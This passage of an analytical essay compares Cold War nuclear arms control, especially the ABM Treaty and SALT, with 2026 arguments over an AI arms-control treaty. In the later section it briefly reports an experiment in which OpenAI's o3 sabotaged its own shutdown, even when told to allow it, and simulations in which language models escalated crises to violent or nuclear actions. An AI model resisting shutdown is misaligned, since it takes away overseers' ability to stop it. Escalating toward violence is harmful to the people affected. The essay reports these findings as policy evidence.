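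Nixon's reasons were also mixed. He publicly said the agreements made both nations safer by limiting a wasteful and dangerous arms race. Privately, as Cameron describes, he shared many of his critics' doubts and thought this was the best deal he could get with Congress opposed to new weapons. He also needed a success because he was running for re-election while the war in Vietnam was going badly. Gavin reads the declassified records as showing that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and never accepted the central argument for stability.

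According to the Heritage Foundation's critical account, *SALT I Revisited*, supporters of the 1972 agreements publicly argued that nuclear war threatened the survival of both the United States and the Soviet Union, and that both would therefore want to keep the terms. Soviet motives are harder to establish. Cameron reports that American defences were Moscow's greatest concern in the talks, which suggests that it feared an American technological lead, but also that Soviet leaders wanted their growing arsenal to bring them prestige. Gavin adds that the Soviets had found the argument against defensive weapons bizarre.

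Missile defence also may not have looked very decisive in 1972. The American system's opponents thought it wouldn't work, and few American experts expected much from the Soviet one. Cheaper measures could have overcome it. The treaty may therefore show that rivals will limit a technology that could become decisive later, while neither expects to win with it soon. That is easier than giving up a weapon they already expect to win with.

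### What the agreements did not stop

In a 1986 work that Tomasik quotes, the political scientist Ted Greenwood found no agreement that had stopped a technical change the United States wanted at the time and could have achieved while the agreement was meant to last. The only possible effect on Soviet programmes came from the limit in SALT II, a 1979 treaty, on the number of warheads that existing missiles could carry. In 1990 Greenwood added that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was arguably more significant, but that it had stopped one use of a known technology, not its development.

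This is strong evidence against the idea that a treaty can hold back a government that wants to race whatever its rival does. It is weaker evidence about trust dilemmas, in which a government wants the weapon only if it expects its rival to build it. A successful agreement then removes the government's desire for the weapon, so Greenwood's test would count the agreement as having stopped nothing. To tell the two situations apart, we would need to know what the government would have wanted without the agreement, and the later history of the ABM Treaty offers some evidence on that.

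The treaty allowed research and some testing, and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. American officials who hoped for a future advantage had insisted on the withdrawal clause. The Reagan administration challenged the treaty's limits in the 1980s, but the new technology it had in mind wasn't ready. By the late 1990s, many of the treaty's opponents thought it was ready. The Clinton administration tried to change the terms, Russia refused, and in December 2001 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would withdraw.

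According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, that administration considered formal arms control dangerous if it hindered any military capability the country needed. This fits the model's prediction that restraint ends when a side comes to believe it can win alone. But American officials had also come to worry about small missile arsenals in what they called "rogue states", and a system built against a few missiles would not have disarmed Russia. Maurer pointed out that officials who had always seen the treaty as a way to gain time could regard the withdrawal as its natural end.

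The 1972 agreements also shifted the competition toward warheads. An interim agreement signed with the ABM Treaty froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It didn't limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the Nixon administration expected the United States to have about 3,200 separately aimed warheads after the agreement expired in 1977, still more than the Soviet Union. In the earlier example of two sides with 200 missiles each, a first strike with one warhead per missile leaves 100 of the victim's missiles. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim three at each target and leave about 25. The stalemate is much less secure, even though the number of launchers is the same. In 1985 Schelling himself complained that arms control had gone wrong by neglecting warhead numbers, accuracy and speed.

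Treaties could even increase support for new weapons. Scoville (1977) wrote that money saved on missile defence often went to offensive programmes, and that winning political support for an agreement meant approving new ones. Trachtenberg (2021), a critic of arms control, similarly writes in *Overselling and Underperforming* that administrations presented several agreements to the Senate as requiring full funding of nuclear modernisation. Actual cuts came with the agreements on intermediate-range and long-range missiles at the end of the Cold War, which American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* attributes largely to Mikhail Gorbachev's initiative.

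The United States kept competing partly to reassure its allies, a motive separate from beating the Soviet Union. It had promised to defend West Germany and other allies, and a perfect nuclear stalemate made that promise hard to believe. Allies who doubted it might build their own bombs. This concern, which two-player models cannot represent, led the United States to look for an edge even while it was negotiating limits.

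### The argument over AI in 2026

In 1946 the leader offered controls and the side behind refused. Opponents of an AI treaty think these positions are now reversed. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants controls because it is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware that runs them, and slowing everyone down would let it catch up. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible to keep its technical superiority, and should deny its adversaries advanced chips and know-how.

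That conclusion rests on hope of winning, but they also argue from fear of losing. They expect China to cheat on any agreement, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and didn't punish, and what they consider a poor Soviet and Russian record of compliance.

Official statements support the same conclusion. Dodge and Hochberg cite Vice President J. D. Vance, who told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. They also cite a White House plan from that July titled *Winning the Race*. Within days, China responded with an action plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a new international body. Dodge and Hochberg read this as an attempt to write the rules, although a government that feared defeat or an accident might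 make the same proposal. According to a closing note, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the part of the paper that covers these events, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

They assume that China will join an agreement only if doing so gives it an advantage over the United States. If all that matters is who comes out ahead, one side's gain is the other's loss and no treaty can help both. But if both sides disliked the gamble, or if racing could cause a disaster, an agreement could benefit both even if it helped the side that is behind more.

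The paper does mention such a danger, citing an experiment in which Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a reason to stop the technology from spreading. They don't discuss whether American speed might add to the danger, which in the model is the main question for any state whose rival is already racing.

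They also cite estimates that Western control of key inputs, such as chips and the tools that make them, has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, the lead is temporary, and the case for speed depends on what the United States could do with it while it lasts. If the lead brought no lasting victory, the United States would end up facing an armed rival, as it did after its atomic monopoly.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take the opposite side, mostly because of the risk of shared disaster. They cite an experiment in which five language models acted as the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Such simulations can show that a model is capable of these choices, but not how often armed forces would let one make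 them. Fujimoto and Benz also argue that past arms control reduced catastrophic risks. Greenwood's finding makes that claim harder to defend for technology itself than for numbers of weapons.

One proposal they discuss, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on fear of losing instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Suppose successful sabotage returns both states to half the prize. If a lone racer wins 90% of decisive contests, *q* is 0.9 and racing costs 0.05, sabotage has to succeed 86% of the time to deter a risk-neutral state and 71% of the time to deter one with square-root utility. In the last section, a 34% chance of early detection was enough to deter the cautious state, because detection led to an open race. A state that dislikes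 gambles fears a contest over everything more than it fears losing its project. The calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, which would deter both sides more but would itself be a disaster for both.

The two papers agree that checking compliance would be very hard. Inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell apart two types that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no such signature, and Dodge and Hochberg write that the same model can produce a legal document or a fraudulent email, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. Fujimoto and Benz respond by asking AI researchers to develop ways of checking. They concede that the time for treaties may not have come and suggest starting with measures that make each side's military AI more visible to the other. New START, the treaty that limited American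 and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so negotiators can't simply extend a working agreement to a new technology.

### How much a few cases can show

The record fits parts of the model. A government far behind refused to stop in 1946, and a later American government left a treaty once it thought the technology was ready. But the model can explain either choice after the fact, by assuming that a state valued half highly if it held back and less if it raced. Carter's condition has the same weakness unless we know what governments hoped and feared before they decided.

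The ABM Treaty is the best example of restraint here, and it had at least five plausible causes: fear of nuclear war, opposition in Congress, the cost of the systems, Nixon's need for a success and the wish to cap Soviet missiles. Any two or three of these might have been enough. Without the rise of American opposition to the Vietnam War, which the model leaves out, Congress might have paid for many more ABM sites.

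Gavin argues that the Cold War eased in 1963 because the two sides reached a political understanding over Germany, not because their weapons were in stable balance. The United States still had great nuclear superiority then, and relations worsened in the 1970s after the 1972 agreements. This sequence makes it hard to credit a stalemate with the improvement, though it doesn't show that a stalemate is useless.

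Better evidence would come from comparing how more and less cautious governments responded to technologies they thought equally decisive, or from finding weapons that governments considered but quietly decided not to develop. Those weapons are easy to miss because a programme that never started leaves few records and no treaty. Maurer notes that historians have few records of Soviet decision-making, so we know much more about why American officials accepted the 1972 limits than about why Soviet officials did.
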